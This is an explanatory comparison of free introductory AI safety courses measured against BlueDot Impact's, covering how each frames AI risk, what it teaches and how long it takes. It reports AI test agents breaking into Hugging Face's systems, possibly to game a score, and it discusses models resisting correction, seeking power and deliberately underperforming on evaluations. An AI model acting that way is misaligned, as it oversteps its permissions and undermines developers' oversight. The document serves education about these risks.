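# Online introductory courses in AI safety other than BlueDot Impact's

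## The courses, and the BlueDot model they are measured against

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially more capable future ones, from causing serious harm. It draws on machine learning, public policy and some philosophy. For years, people who wanted to learn it had to read blog posts and papers in whatever order they found them. An introductory AI safety course gives newcomers ordered material on what advanced AI may be able to do, why that could go badly and what people propose to do about it. These courses usually last a few weeks and are usually free.

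The courses use some of the same terms. A syllabus lists the topics and material in the order the learner meets them. It can be based on a textbook or on selected readings, which are articles, papers and videos by many authors that the course maker has chosen and arranged. A cohort is a small group that takes the course on the same dates and meets each week, mostly by video call. A facilitator leads the cohort's discussion, usually without lecturing. A self-paced course has no cohort or facilitator, and the learner takes it alone at any time.

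Some courses end with a project phase, a few weeks in which participants produce something of their own. What counts as a project varies a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* page, for example, honours two pieces from a summer 2025 cohort that have little in common: a method for detecting hijacked control flow in systems of several AI agents, and an essay on whether AI systems reason. (The Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, is a US non-profit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks.)

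A certificate shows little more than that someone finished the course. Under the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* outline, participants earn one by attending the discussions and submitting a project. *AI Safety Courses*, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA)'s list of programmes that teach from its textbook, gives similar requirements, also without an exam: attendance at 80% or more of sessions, reading and active discussion, and a final project or equivalent.

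### The BlueDot model

BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, grew out of dissatisfaction with a reading group. In late 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post its members had read. Newcomers lacked the context to follow and stopped coming, while people who already knew the field learned little. The researcher Richard Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum, and EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, organised the teaching. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world took the course first, in two cohorts of five between January and March 2021, so that they could then lead cohorts themselves.

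The second round, in summer 2021, set the pattern. It had 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Groups of about five, matched by technical background, met once a week for seven weeks. Each discussion lasted 1.5 hours and followed about 2 hours of reading. The programme began with a talk on machine learning for those who needed it and ended with an optional four-week project of roughly ten hours. The organisers put accountability first among the benefits they claimed for the format, saying that people did the reading because a group was waiting to discuss it.

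Demand for the courses soon outgrew a local student project. Jamie Bernardi, who began running them in 2021, recalls that this demand led him and his co-founders to set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a foundation. According to the timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us*, 400 people took the first AI safety course that year. By November 2026 the organisation had 20 staff, most of them in San Francisco and London, and had raised $71 million.

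Newcomers now start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The course takes 25 hours, spread over either five weeks or five days. Each unit has 3 hours of reading and writing and a 2-hour video discussion among about eight peers, with an AI safety expert as facilitator. The course is free, and those who finish get a certificate. BlueDot requires no particular background but describes the course as meant for people "new to working on AI safety, not new to thinking hard". The five units start with the race to build AGI and end with the participant's own plan for contributing.

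The format has changed little in five years. The original seven weeks, each with 1.5 hours of discussion and 2 hours of reading, came to 24.5 hours, almost exactly the length of the present course. Groups are now somewhat larger, and a participant can finish in a working week. The bigger change is in what BlueDot does beyond the discussions. In *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot calls what it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Staff look for promising participants during the course, introduce them to people who are hiring, and give grants to some who want to start projects. The introductory course is therefore partly a way to find recruits, and few of the alternatives have anything comparable.

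*Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six weeks or six days and expects participants to know roughly how developers train a large language model. BlueDot Impact also lists a 25-hour course on AI governance, a 30-hour course on biosecurity, a 30-hour project course with weekly mentoring, and The Future of AI, a two-hour self-paced introduction. Other groups may use its curriculum too. For example, terms that BlueDot Impact published in 2026 allow a student society to follow the *AGI Strategy* readings and exercises and advertise this as its own independent course, so two people who say they have "done the BlueDot course" may have had quite different facilitators.

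BlueDot's current total for the number of people it has trained, published on its *About us* page on 27 November 2026, is more than 10,000. The figure was over 7,000 on BlueDot Impact's profile on the job board Impactpool in April 2026. It was still over 5,000 in a summary of the courses on BlueDot's own site on 27 July 2026, but that text was almost certainly out of date. The three numbers look like successive counts of the same thing. They include people who took governance and biosecurity courses, and BlueDot uses "trained" for everyone who has taken a course, so 10,000 is not the number of people who have completed an introduction to AI safety.

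### The alternatives

Three programmes keep the weekly discussion group. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) launched its facilitated course in 2024, together with its textbook, Hendrycks (2024), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. As announced in *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, the course has nine weeks of discussion and then four weeks of project work, at around five hours a week, which makes it a good deal longer than BlueDot's.

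AI Safety Collab differs in that it supports groups run by other people. According to *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) set it up to give local chapters the resources and organisational help to run a course. In the winter 2026 round, AI Safety Collab trained facilitators and handled applications and scheduling, and the groups studied the AI Safety Atlas.

The third course is a campus programme run by MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group. It is an eight-week reading group with teaching assistants, and MAIA opened a virtual version for the summer of 2026. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets no work outside the weekly meetings, whereas reading and writing take up more than half the hours at BlueDot.

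The rest are for people studying alone, although groups also use them. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is CeSIA's open textbook. Its funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, presented it as a complement to BlueDot. According to the application, BlueDot selects the best existing explanations, while the Atlas supplies new ones that other programmes can build on.

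Introduction to ML Safety, which CAIS released in 2022, is the most technical of the set. It has lectures, homework and coding tasks. The listing *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* describes an eight-week facilitated run for students who already knew deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). The 75-minute course from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, which Vika and Shah (2025) announced in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*, is at the other extreme. Google DeepMind's *AGI safety course workbook* begins with a toy robot that scores a point for every box it pushes into a hole, although its designers want it to push only one.

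| Course | Maker | First year | Length | Main material | Facilitator | Prior knowledge | Price | Open in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS textbook | CAIS | 2024 | Eight chapters | Textbook | No | None | Free online; print copies on sale | Yes |
| CAIS facilitated course | CAIS | 2024 | 9 weeks, then a 4-week project | CAIS textbook and lecture videos | Yes | None | Free | No announced intake |
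| CAIS Coursera course | CAIS | 2026 | Three modules | Shorter, updated version of the CAIS textbook | No | None stated | Free | Yes |
| The Atlas | CeSIA | 2024 | Nine chapters, over 600 pages | Textbook | Only where a group teaches from it | None stated | Free | Yes |
| Introduction to ML Safety | CAIS | 2022 | 8 weeks in the 2023 run | Lectures, readings, homework, coding | In the 2023 run; otherwise no | Deep learning | Free | Yes, for self-study |
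| DeepMind short course | Google DeepMind | 2025 | 75 minutes | Recorded talks and exercises | No | None stated | Free | Yes |
| AI Safety Collab | ENAIS with local groups | By 2024 | Orientation week, then 4 weeks of discussion (winter 2026) | The Atlas | Yes | None stated | No fee listed | No announced introductory round |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | MAIA, at MIT | By 2026 | 8 weeks | Selected readings | Yes | None stated; includes a machine-learning primer | No fee listed | No announced intake |

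The last column matters most to anyone who wants to start now, but the evidence behind it is uneven. CAIS's page for its facilitated course still lists applications as open for July to October 2024, but the course continued after that. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025), a notice from a CAIS staff member to a political science mailing list, advertised a cohort running from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, the last with known dates. On 13 October 2026, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter* announced "a new introductory course on AI safety", most likely the one on Coursera. CAIS may be moving its teaching from small groups to self-paced study, but this is a guess based only on the dates.

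AI Safety Collab's last known introductory round ended on 1 March 2026. By November its page was devoted to the *Better Futures Fellowship*, a nine-week programme on how to make the future go well if humanity survives. The organisers say the fellowship is not an introduction to AI safety and expect applicants to know the field already. At MIT, applications for the virtual summer course closed on 22 May, and the September version of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still showed the summer curriculum and gave no dates for another intake. A student group like MAIA could easily open a new round at the start of a term.

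Of the self-paced courses, the CAIS textbook and the Coursera course were both available in late November 2026. For the Atlas, the DeepMind course and Introduction to ML Safety, the latest evidence is from May 2026, when the directory *Self-study* still listed all three. Free texts and recordings seldom vanish within half a year, so these are probably still available too. A newcomer in December 2026 who is willing to study alone therefore has five free options in the table. One who wants a group and a facilitator can take BlueDot's course, wait for another course's intake, or find a local group that is running its own.

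The table omits many options. *Self-study* has two dozen entries, including university courses at Harvard and Stanford and several reading lists for people who have already chosen a research agenda. New programs also keep appearing. One is Lens Academy, which combines student groups with an AI tutor. In early 2026 it was finishing a seven-week trial with 20 students and preparing a larger run for April.

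### Five points of comparison

Someone choosing between these courses has five differences to weigh:

- Framing is a course's account of what the danger is, what causes it and which disciplines can deal with it.
- Breadth is the range of subjects a course covers, set against the hours it allows for them.
- Kind of material is the choice between a textbook written as one continuous explanation and a set of selected readings by many authors.
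- Facilitation is the presence or absence of a person who leads a group through the material on fixed dates.
- Audience is the set of people a course maker has in mind, including what they already know and what they hope to do afterwards.

These differences are linked. A 75-minute course doesn't need a weekly cohort, and a course for people who can already train neural networks will cover different material from one for political scientists. The CAIS facilitated course differs from BlueDot's in both its main text and its length, so if its participants learned more or less than BlueDot's, the difference couldn't be attributed to the textbook alone.

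## How each course describes the danger

Two courses can cover the same topics and still disagree about the main problem. Suppose both cover competition between AI companies and deception by AI models. One presents the deceptive model as the danger, and competition as the reason there is so little time to fix it. The other presents competition as the danger, and deceptive models as one of several things that hurried companies will release. A student persuaded by the first course will probably want to learn machine learning, while one persuaded by the second has more reason to study regulation or treaties.

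### The CAIS framing

CAIS settled on its framing before it had a textbook. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the ways AI could cause a catastrophe into four sources, and Hendrycks kept the same headings for the textbook's opening chapter:

- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm, for example to create a pathogen, spread propaganda or watch a whole population.
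- AI race: competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand control over to them, although this is in nobody's interest.
- Organizational risks: accidents happen because AI systems are complex and so are the organisations that develop them.
- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

The headings group dangers by cause rather than by type of harm, a difference illustrated by two historical cases in the overview. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk let anthrax escape through poor maintenance and a procedural failure, and at least 66 people died. The harm was similar, but restricting access to dangerous materials might have stopped the cult and would not have fixed the laboratory's poor maintenance.

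Organizational risks are the most distinctive part of the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues separate them from the AI race because catastrophes also happen when there is little competition. The space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the Challenger shuttle exploded, and Chernobyl was a state project with no foreign rival. If they are right, an agreement to end the race for advanced AI would still leave a serious danger of accidents. Challenger is a less clear example than they suggest, since by their own account NASA had come to put the pace of launches ahead of safety. But NASA evidently hurried without a competitor, which is also a reason to look inside organizations as well as at the rivalry between them.

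Hendrycks and colleagues explain such accidents using the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a maintenance tag hid the lights showing that a critical valve was closed. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI is in a worse position than nuclear power, because AI developers have no theory of their systems comparable to the well-established theory that reactor engineers use. They therefore want organisations to concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, through several layers of defence, outside audits and a safety culture in which staff can raise concerns without fear of punishment.

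CAIS discusses misalignment mostly under rogue AIs, one of the four sources of risk it describes. In many other accounts of AI safety, misalignment is the whole subject. The rogue AI category includes proxy gaming, in which a system pursues a flawed stand-in for what its makers want and exploits the difference. It also covers goals that drift over time, systems that seek power and systems that only appear to be under control.

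The choice of disciplines follows from this. In the textbook's launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) calls safe AI "more than just a machine learning problem" and loosely matches each source of risk to a chapter. Rogue AIs go with the chapter on making single systems safe, organizational risks with safety engineering, the AI race with collective action problems, and malicious use with governance. Only the chapter on single systems is mainly about machine learning. CAIS chose tools that apply equally to people, companies, states and AI systems, partly because it expects the specific risks to keep changing.

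Game theory, for example, can explain why companies might skip safety tests. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to spend six months testing a new model. A company that releases at once gains customers if its rival is still testing, and avoids losing them if its rival has also released. Each therefore does better commercially by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, and both end up with a more dangerous product than if they had both tested. This can happen even if neither company is malicious or ignorant. Better testing methods wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because the companies would still have a reason not to use them.

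CAIS also draws on safety engineering and complex systems theory. Safety engineers study how whole installations fail, including their managers and operators as well as their components. Complex systems theory deals with systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts, and CAIS uses it to explain why developers may struggle to control the goals that emerge in an AI system.

The Coursera course emphasizes institutions even more, judging by its outline. Hendrycks divided it into modules on what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing AI. Technical safety research has no module of its own, though the module on risks may cover it.

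The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has also published a list of what sets its facilitated course apart, without naming any other course. CAIS says the course has a relatively broad scope, covering malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement (people losing abilities and control because they depend on AI) as well as misalignment and loss of control. It also says the course is strongly linked to established research on organisational and structural sources of risk, safety engineering, complex systems, and theories of competition that include bargaining and evolution. The broad scope separates the course from DeepMind's but hardly from the Atlas, which also covers misuse and large-scale social effects. The use of older disciplines does more to distinguish the course's framing.

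### The Atlas and the DeepMind course

CeSIA's Atlas groups risks by who or what is responsible for the harm. The *Risk Decomposition* section of its risk chapter has three categories. In misuse, the harm comes from the goals of people who use the AI system as a tool. In misalignment, problems in the system's design or in how it learned lead it to cause harm that no human intended. Systemic risks arise when AI becomes part of large systems such as markets or politics, and responsibility is spread so widely that nobody can pin down the cause. They can occur even if every AI system is aligned and everyone uses AI responsibly.

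CeSIA grades the severity of a harm separately from its cause, so any cause can go with any severity. Some harms are serious but local, such as an attack on one country's power grid. CeSIA calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens the survival of roughly 10% or more of the world's population, and existential if humanity could never recover from it. The Atlas can therefore discuss a regional financial crisis and human extinction within one scheme, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors set out to explain catastrophes.

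CeSIA acknowledges that its categories overlap. Its example is a system with the wrong goals that does damage partly because of how people have connected it to the rest of the world, which is both misalignment and systemic risk. CeSIA's *Misuse Risks* presents the division as an aid to explanation, and real events will probably mix all three. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 countries support, uses almost the same headings. According to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, they are misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" is a wider term than misalignment, since a machine can malfunction without pursuing any goal, but someone who learns from the Atlas should still find policy documents easy to follow.

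CAIS and CeSIA disagree most clearly about competition. At CeSIA, Grey, Segerie and colleagues treat race dynamics as amplifying all the other risks rather than as a separate category. CAIS counts the AI race as a source of catastrophe in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could produce dangerous systems without any design error. If developers keep the AI systems that compete best and drop the rest, a kind of natural selection may favour selfish systems over many generations. A reliable and cheap method of aligning AI would remove much of the danger if competition only amplifies misalignment, but if competition is itself a source of danger, developers might still choose a less safe system because it outcompetes the safer one. BlueDot is closer to CAIS on this point, since its *AGI Strategy* course opens with the race to build AGI.

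The DeepMind short course's main argument for extreme risk starts from a single AI system. The course first gives some evidence that AI is on the way to superhuman abilities, then introduces instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help with many different final goals. Staying switched on is the usual example, because a system can't achieve much after someone turns it off. More money or computing power would also help with almost any goal. A system that can plan, and whose goal is slightly wrong, therefore has a reason to resist correction and gather resources, even though nobody gave it either aim and it bears no one ill will.

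One reader of the course announcement illustrated the point with an imaginary AI chess tutor. Its owners want it to teach people to play well, but its actual goal is to play as many turns of chess as possible. It drags out games, confuses its pupils with needlessly difficult moves, and lets them improve just enough that they don't give up. The reader added that the tutor might not need to plan any of this, since training alone could produce the same habits. That is a fair question to put to the course, because a tutor with bad habits is only a nuisance, while the argument for extreme risk requires a system that can work out new ways to avoid correction.

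The course then explains two ways a system could acquire a wrong goal. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their error, as with the workbook's box-pushing robot. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback during training is correct, but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards, and the difference only appears in new situations. A better scoring rule would fix the first problem but might do nothing for the second. The course then covers DeepMind's technical work and finally governance, mainly the safety practices of developers and the institutions around them.

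Introduction to ML Safety also focuses on technical research, but *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that CAIS did not want to assume students would be open to the idea of existential risk.

| Topic | CAIS textbook | The Atlas | DeepMind short course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm by people | A source of risk | A category of risk | No talk of its own |
| AI systems with unintended goals | A source of risk, as rogue AIs | A category of risk, as misalignment | The starting point and main subject |
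| Competition between developers | A source of risk | A factor that worsens every category | No talk of its own |
| Poor safety culture | A source of risk, as organizational risks | Mainly part of the remedy for systemic risks | Part of governance, through developers' safety practices |

### UNESCO's course on AI ethics

On 20 July 2026, UNESCO launched a free course on the ethics of AI, made with LG AI Research, the AI laboratory of the South Korean company LG. The course is on Coursera, like CAIS's, so a newcomer could easily take the two for alternatives. FE News' *UNESCO launches first free course on Coursera* describes it as a nine-hour course for students, researchers, policymakers and technology leaders that requires no advanced technical knowledge.

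UNESCO and LG describe the problem as a gap between principles and practice. Although 193 countries have endorsed UNESCO's framework on AI ethics, Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, said that "what's missing is the practice". Learners therefore work on projects in which they turn ideas such as privacy, transparency, sustainability and human autonomy into decisions and policies. In this view, harm comes from people who design, use or govern AI without enough care for principles they already accept, and the remedy is to train them. This view does not obviously cover AI systems that work against their own developers.

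The UNESCO course, which covers privacy and autonomy, counts as an introduction to AI safety if the term means preventing any harm from AI. Its interest in ethics doesn't disqualify it, since the CAIS textbook also has sections on fairness and wellbeing. Researchers are still discussing the boundary between safety and ethics, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is about bringing the two fields together. But the other courses compared here focus on severe harm from increasingly capable systems, and the UNESCO launch announcement mentions neither catastrophe nor loss of control. The course itself may touch on both, since the announcement isn't a full syllabus. For now it is best classed as an introduction to the responsible use of AI, and not as a substitute for BlueDot's course or the Atlas.

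Some critics would say this definition of AI safety is wrong. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI, which armies already use to kill people. She was criticising AI companies, not courses. Her complaint would be fair against a course that covered only misaligned goals, but it applies less to CAIS, which discusses autonomous weapons as part of the topic of the AI race.

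### One incident, several explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The textbooks and DeepMind's talks came out before the incident, so the following analysis of it uses their ideas but was not written by the course makers.

The break-in alone doesn't prove the agents' motive, but suppose they did it to get a better score on their test. The DeepMind course would explain this as specification gaming, because the score rewarded something other than what the testers wanted. Its talk on instrumental subgoals adds that an agent might seek access to somebody else's computers because such access is useful for many goals. The Atlas chapter on specification would explain the break-in the same way, as reward hacking, which means finding unintended ways to maximise a reward. The CAIS textbook would call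 it proxy gaming, which it covers under rogue AIs.

The classification also depends on whether the agents knew that their developers would object. *Risk Areas*, a summary of a report on AGI safety and security, reserves "misalignment" for actions that an AI system knows its developer did not intend. It classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake, so the same break-in could be either. CeSIA's question about responsibility is no easier to answer, because OpenAI did not intend the attack, which points to misalignment, but it did build the agents and run the test.

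CAIS's material offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on the agents' motive. A reader who treats the break-in as an organizational risk would ask why an agent in a test could do harm outside it, and which layers of defence failed. Some evidence supports this reading. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that independent researchers have since found more incidents with OpenAI's agents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and blamed the industry's culture in an essay quoted at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the blogger thezvi. However, Robinson was writing about OpenAI and the industry in general, not about this break-in. An explanation based on the Atlas would also include safety culture, but mainly as something to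 improve when dealing with systemic risks.

The remaining explanation is competitive pressure, which CAIS classes under the AI race and the Atlas lists among its amplifying factors. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies are too focused on racing and that safety is falling behind. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, made the same charge when he resigned from Anthropic in September, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He is well placed to describe the mood at both companies, but his statement doesn't show that haste caused this failure.

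KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since four developers have had similar accidents, one company's bad management can't be the whole explanation. But a shared pressure to hurry or a shared tendency in the models could produce this pattern, so it doesn't show whether the cause is the AI race or misalignment. Meta attributed its own incident to a "misconfiguration" during testing, which sounds more like an organisational failure than either of these.

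These explanations could all be true, but they call for different work. Someone who had taken only the DeepMind course would look for a better scoring rule and better ways to oversee what agents know and do. A reader of the CAIS textbook would also ask how OpenAI approved the test and who could have stopped it. UNESCO's learners could at least ask about transparency and whether OpenAI told the public enough. Better containment might have prevented the damage without changing the agents' goals, so a purely technical account of misalignment would leave out a remedy that was available at the time.

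### Course makers with positions of their own

None of these course makers is neutral. Google DeepMind develops advanced AI, and its researchers devote most of the short course's later parts to "our" technical approach and "our" governance approach. When they released the course, they invited people who liked it to apply for jobs on their team. The outline has no talk on whether a company like Google DeepMind should be building advanced AI at all. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be using their warnings about AI to set the terms of their own safety rules. They weren't talking about Google DeepMind or about teaching, but a developer's course on AI safety invites the same suspicion.

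CAIS campaigns openly. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build the AI systems it warns about, ones that improve themselves and escape human control. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if safety measures were inadequate, and that CAIS alleges it tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. At least 80 people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). By 24 November, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatories.

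The statement is a public accusation, and Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that it is not a technical test of Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Around the start of December, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to meet safety standards. KTVU quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

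This matters for the course because Hendrycks directs CAIS, wrote its textbook and co-writes the newsletter. The statement uses the textbook's framing, in which a well-meaning company can still cause a catastrophe by racing or by loosening its own rules. A student who learned this framing from CAIS may find the accusation persuasive before hearing Anthropic's side. However, CAIS probably did not devise the framing for the campaign, since the four categories were in print by 2023.

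CAIS and the blogger thezvi agree that organisations matter but disagree about how to treat Anthropic. Like CAIS, thezvi judges AI developers by their safety culture. He finds it insufficient everywhere, but he thinks Anthropic works hard at its culture and rates it well above OpenAI's.

In the newsletter, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) questions other organisations' independence in turn, claiming that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are "roughly its sole funder", so other organisations are afraid to criticise the company. If so, courses from organisations that stay quiet might also be biased, but less visibly. The claim is too sweeping for at least one of these courses, since Grey, Segerie and colleagues name Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as the funder of the Atlas.

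The best defence of these courses is that somebody has to decide what to treat as a cause and what to leave out, and people who know the subject well enough to teach it usually have views on it. Readers can allow for those views more easily when they are stated openly. DeepMind's researchers label their approach as their own. In its course outline, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) suggests that participants in its facilitated course might use the final project to critique claims about AI safety that they disagree with. Readers can also check the arguments without trusting the people who make them. For example, they can judge whether Challenger is a good analogy for an AI accident by looking at what happened at NASA, regardless of what Hendrycks thinks of Anthropic.

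This defence is stronger for what a course includes than for what it omits. A newcomer can question an argument on the page, but will find it hard to notice that a course on AI risk has no talk on competition, or that a company's account of governance leaves out the question of whether the company should stop. The omissions become clear when the newcomer compares the course with a second one. This takes little more than an evening, and organisations as different as CAIS and Google DeepMind offer free material.

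## How much each course covers, and in how many hours

The more topics a course covers in a given number of hours, the less time it can spend on each. A course with 20 hours of study can spend two hours on each of ten topics or four hours on each of five. Two hours is enough to learn what a problem is and why people worry about it. Comparing the proposed solutions takes longer, and trying one out takes longer still. A longer course could cover more topics in depth, but many participants study alongside a job.

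### What is on each syllabus

Four of the courses have outlines detailed enough to compare topic by topic:

- CAIS textbook: Hendrycks has eight chapters, on catastrophic risks, AI fundamentals, single-agent safety (making one AI system safe), safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics, collective action problems and governance.
- The Atlas: Grey, Segerie and colleagues have nine, on capabilities, risks, strategies, governance, evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do), specification (how to tell a system what people want), generalization (which goals it actually learns), scalable oversight (how to supervise work that humans struggle to check) and interpretability (how models work inside).
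- Introduction to ML Safety: *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* lists seven sections, on background, hazard analysis, robustness (behaving acceptably in unusual or hostile conditions), monitoring, alignment, systemic safety and existential risk.
- MIT's AI Safety Fundamentals: MAIA's summer 2026 syllabus opens with a self-paced primer on machine learning. The eight weeks then deal with trends and timelines, outer alignment (whether the reward matches what people want), inner alignment (whether the system really learns the goal its trainers rewarded), threat models, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations, governance and liability, and careers.

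In the table, "full" means at least one chapter, section or week is mainly about the topic. "Part" means the topic comes up within a unit on something else, and "absent" means the outline doesn't mention it, although a teacher might.

| Topic | CAIS textbook | The Atlas | Introduction to ML Safety | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI systems work | Full | Part | Full, as a review | Full, self-paced |
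| Forecasts of progress | Part | Full | Absent | Full |
| Misuse | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Misalignment | Part | Full, two chapters | Full | Full, two weeks |
| Interpretability | Part | Full | Part | Part |
| Evaluations | Part | Full | Absent | Part |
| Oversight | Part | Full | Absent | Full |
| Safety engineering | Full | Part | Full | Absent |
| Ethics | Full | Absent | Part | Absent |
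| Game theory | Full | Absent | Part, through cooperative AI | Absent |
| Corporate and national governance | Full | Full | Absent | Full |

The CAIS textbook is the only one of the four with no gaps, but it covers technical topics briefly. Misalignment, interpretability, evaluations and oversight are mostly confined to the 61-page chapter on single-agent safety, about an eighth of the main text. Evaluations get roughly a page. CeSIA devotes a whole chapter to them, *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), which it presents as a literature review. The chapter includes the reasons to distrust a good result, namely that a test can't easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that a model might deliberately underperform. Five of the Atlas's nine chapters are technical, and its outline includes neither ethics nor game theory.

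Introduction to ML Safety has the most gaps. Its makers excluded any research area without an empirical machine-learning component, which rules out most of governance. The gaps also depend on which topics have rows in the table. A row for robustness would show another full unit for the course, and its monitoring section teaches skills close to evaluation, such as detecting anomalies.

None of the four gives misuse a full unit, which is odd given how prominent it is in the CAIS and CeSIA accounts of risk. The CAIS textbook gives more space to the remedies, in its governance chapter, than to misuse itself. Even this textbook omits many present harms, including misinformation, privacy breaches and environmental damage, which Hendrycks left out on the grounds that other authors had already covered them well.

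### What the hours allow

The Center for AI Safety's facilitated course allows 2 to 3 hours of preparation for each of eight content sessions, or 16 to 24 hours in all. The textbook by Hendrycks has 543 pages, 494 of them before the references and index. To read those 494 pages in the time allowed, a participant would have to cover 21 to 31 pages an hour. At about 500 words a page, the faster rate is about 260 words a minute. Many adults can read ordinary prose at that speed, but they would have no time left to take notes or reread a difficult argument.

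Some weeks would be much harder than others. The course seems to cover about a chapter of the book each week, since CAIS names the first two weeks after chapters. The shortest chapter, on complex systems, has 41 pages, or 14 to 21 an hour. The longest, on collective action problems, has 84, or 28 to 42 an hour, and at the upper end of that range a participant would be skimming. The figure of 21 to 31 pages an hour assumes that participants read the whole book, but CAIS may well assign less. Its course outline mentions "assigned readings and other content" without listing the pages, and participants have to fit lecture videos into the same hours. Hendrycks calls the book "skimmable and somewhat modular" and invites readers to choose their chapters.

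CeSIA estimates that the main text takes 94 minutes to read in the chapter on capabilities (Grey and Segerie, 2024, *Chapter 01*), 122 in the one on risks (Grey and Segerie, 2024, *Chapter 02*) and 119 in the one on governance (Martinet, 2024, *Chapter 04*). If the other six chapters are of similar length, the whole Atlas takes about 17 hours without its appendices. That is quick for a book of over 600 pages, so a careful reader will probably need longer. To finish the book in the four discussion weeks of AI Safety Collab's winter 2026 round, a group would have needed to read for more than four hours a week.

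At MIT, students do all the reading during the weekly meetings. MAIA doesn't say how long these last, but the Brown AI Safety Team's *Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024), for a similar eight-week programme, divides each two-hour meeting into about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. If MIT's meetings follow the same pattern, its students would read for about eight hours in total, between a third and a half of the preparation time in the CAIS course. They would still cover eight of the eleven topics in the table.

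Hendrycks shortened his own textbook into a three-module Coursera course with no separate units on safety engineering, complex systems, ethics or game theory, though the modules may cover parts of them. These subjects most distinguish the textbook from the Atlas, so the shorter course probably omits much of what makes the longer one unusual.

### Interpretability and competition in more depth

Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to try to find out why it gives the answers it does. Hendrycks covers the subject in about ten pages (118 to 127), explaining why machine-learning systems are opaque, why it would help to see inside them and what approaches people have tried. A reader could then explain the problem to a colleague, but wouldn't have learned a method properly.

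The Atlas covers interpretability in much more depth. CeSIA's chapter *What is Interpretability?* concentrates on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers reverse-engineer a network from its smallest parts upward, and explains some of the methods step by step. For example, to see what one neuron responds to, a researcher can start with an image of random noise and calculate how to change it so that the neuron activates more strongly. The researcher then makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process until the image shows the pattern that the neuron has learned to detect.

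With this method, a researcher only observes the network. The Atlas also covers activation patching, in which a researcher copies some of the model's internal values from one run into another. If the answer changes, those values probably helped to produce it. After this chapter, a student should be able to explain how researchers test a claim about a model's inner workings. The chapter calls for more preparation, because CeSIA recommends that readers first know two standard neural network designs, the transformer and the CNN, and the Atlas has no chapter on how they work.

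MIT's programme gives the topic half a week and has different aims. MAIA wants participants to be able to describe "at a high level" what three methods reveal, name at least one finding about a leading model, and give the best case for and against relying on interpretability to catch deceptive AI. The case against comes from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who thinks interpretability will never do this reliably and should be one defence among several. These aims are sensible for so little time, and meeting them would let a student follow the debate but not carry out the research.

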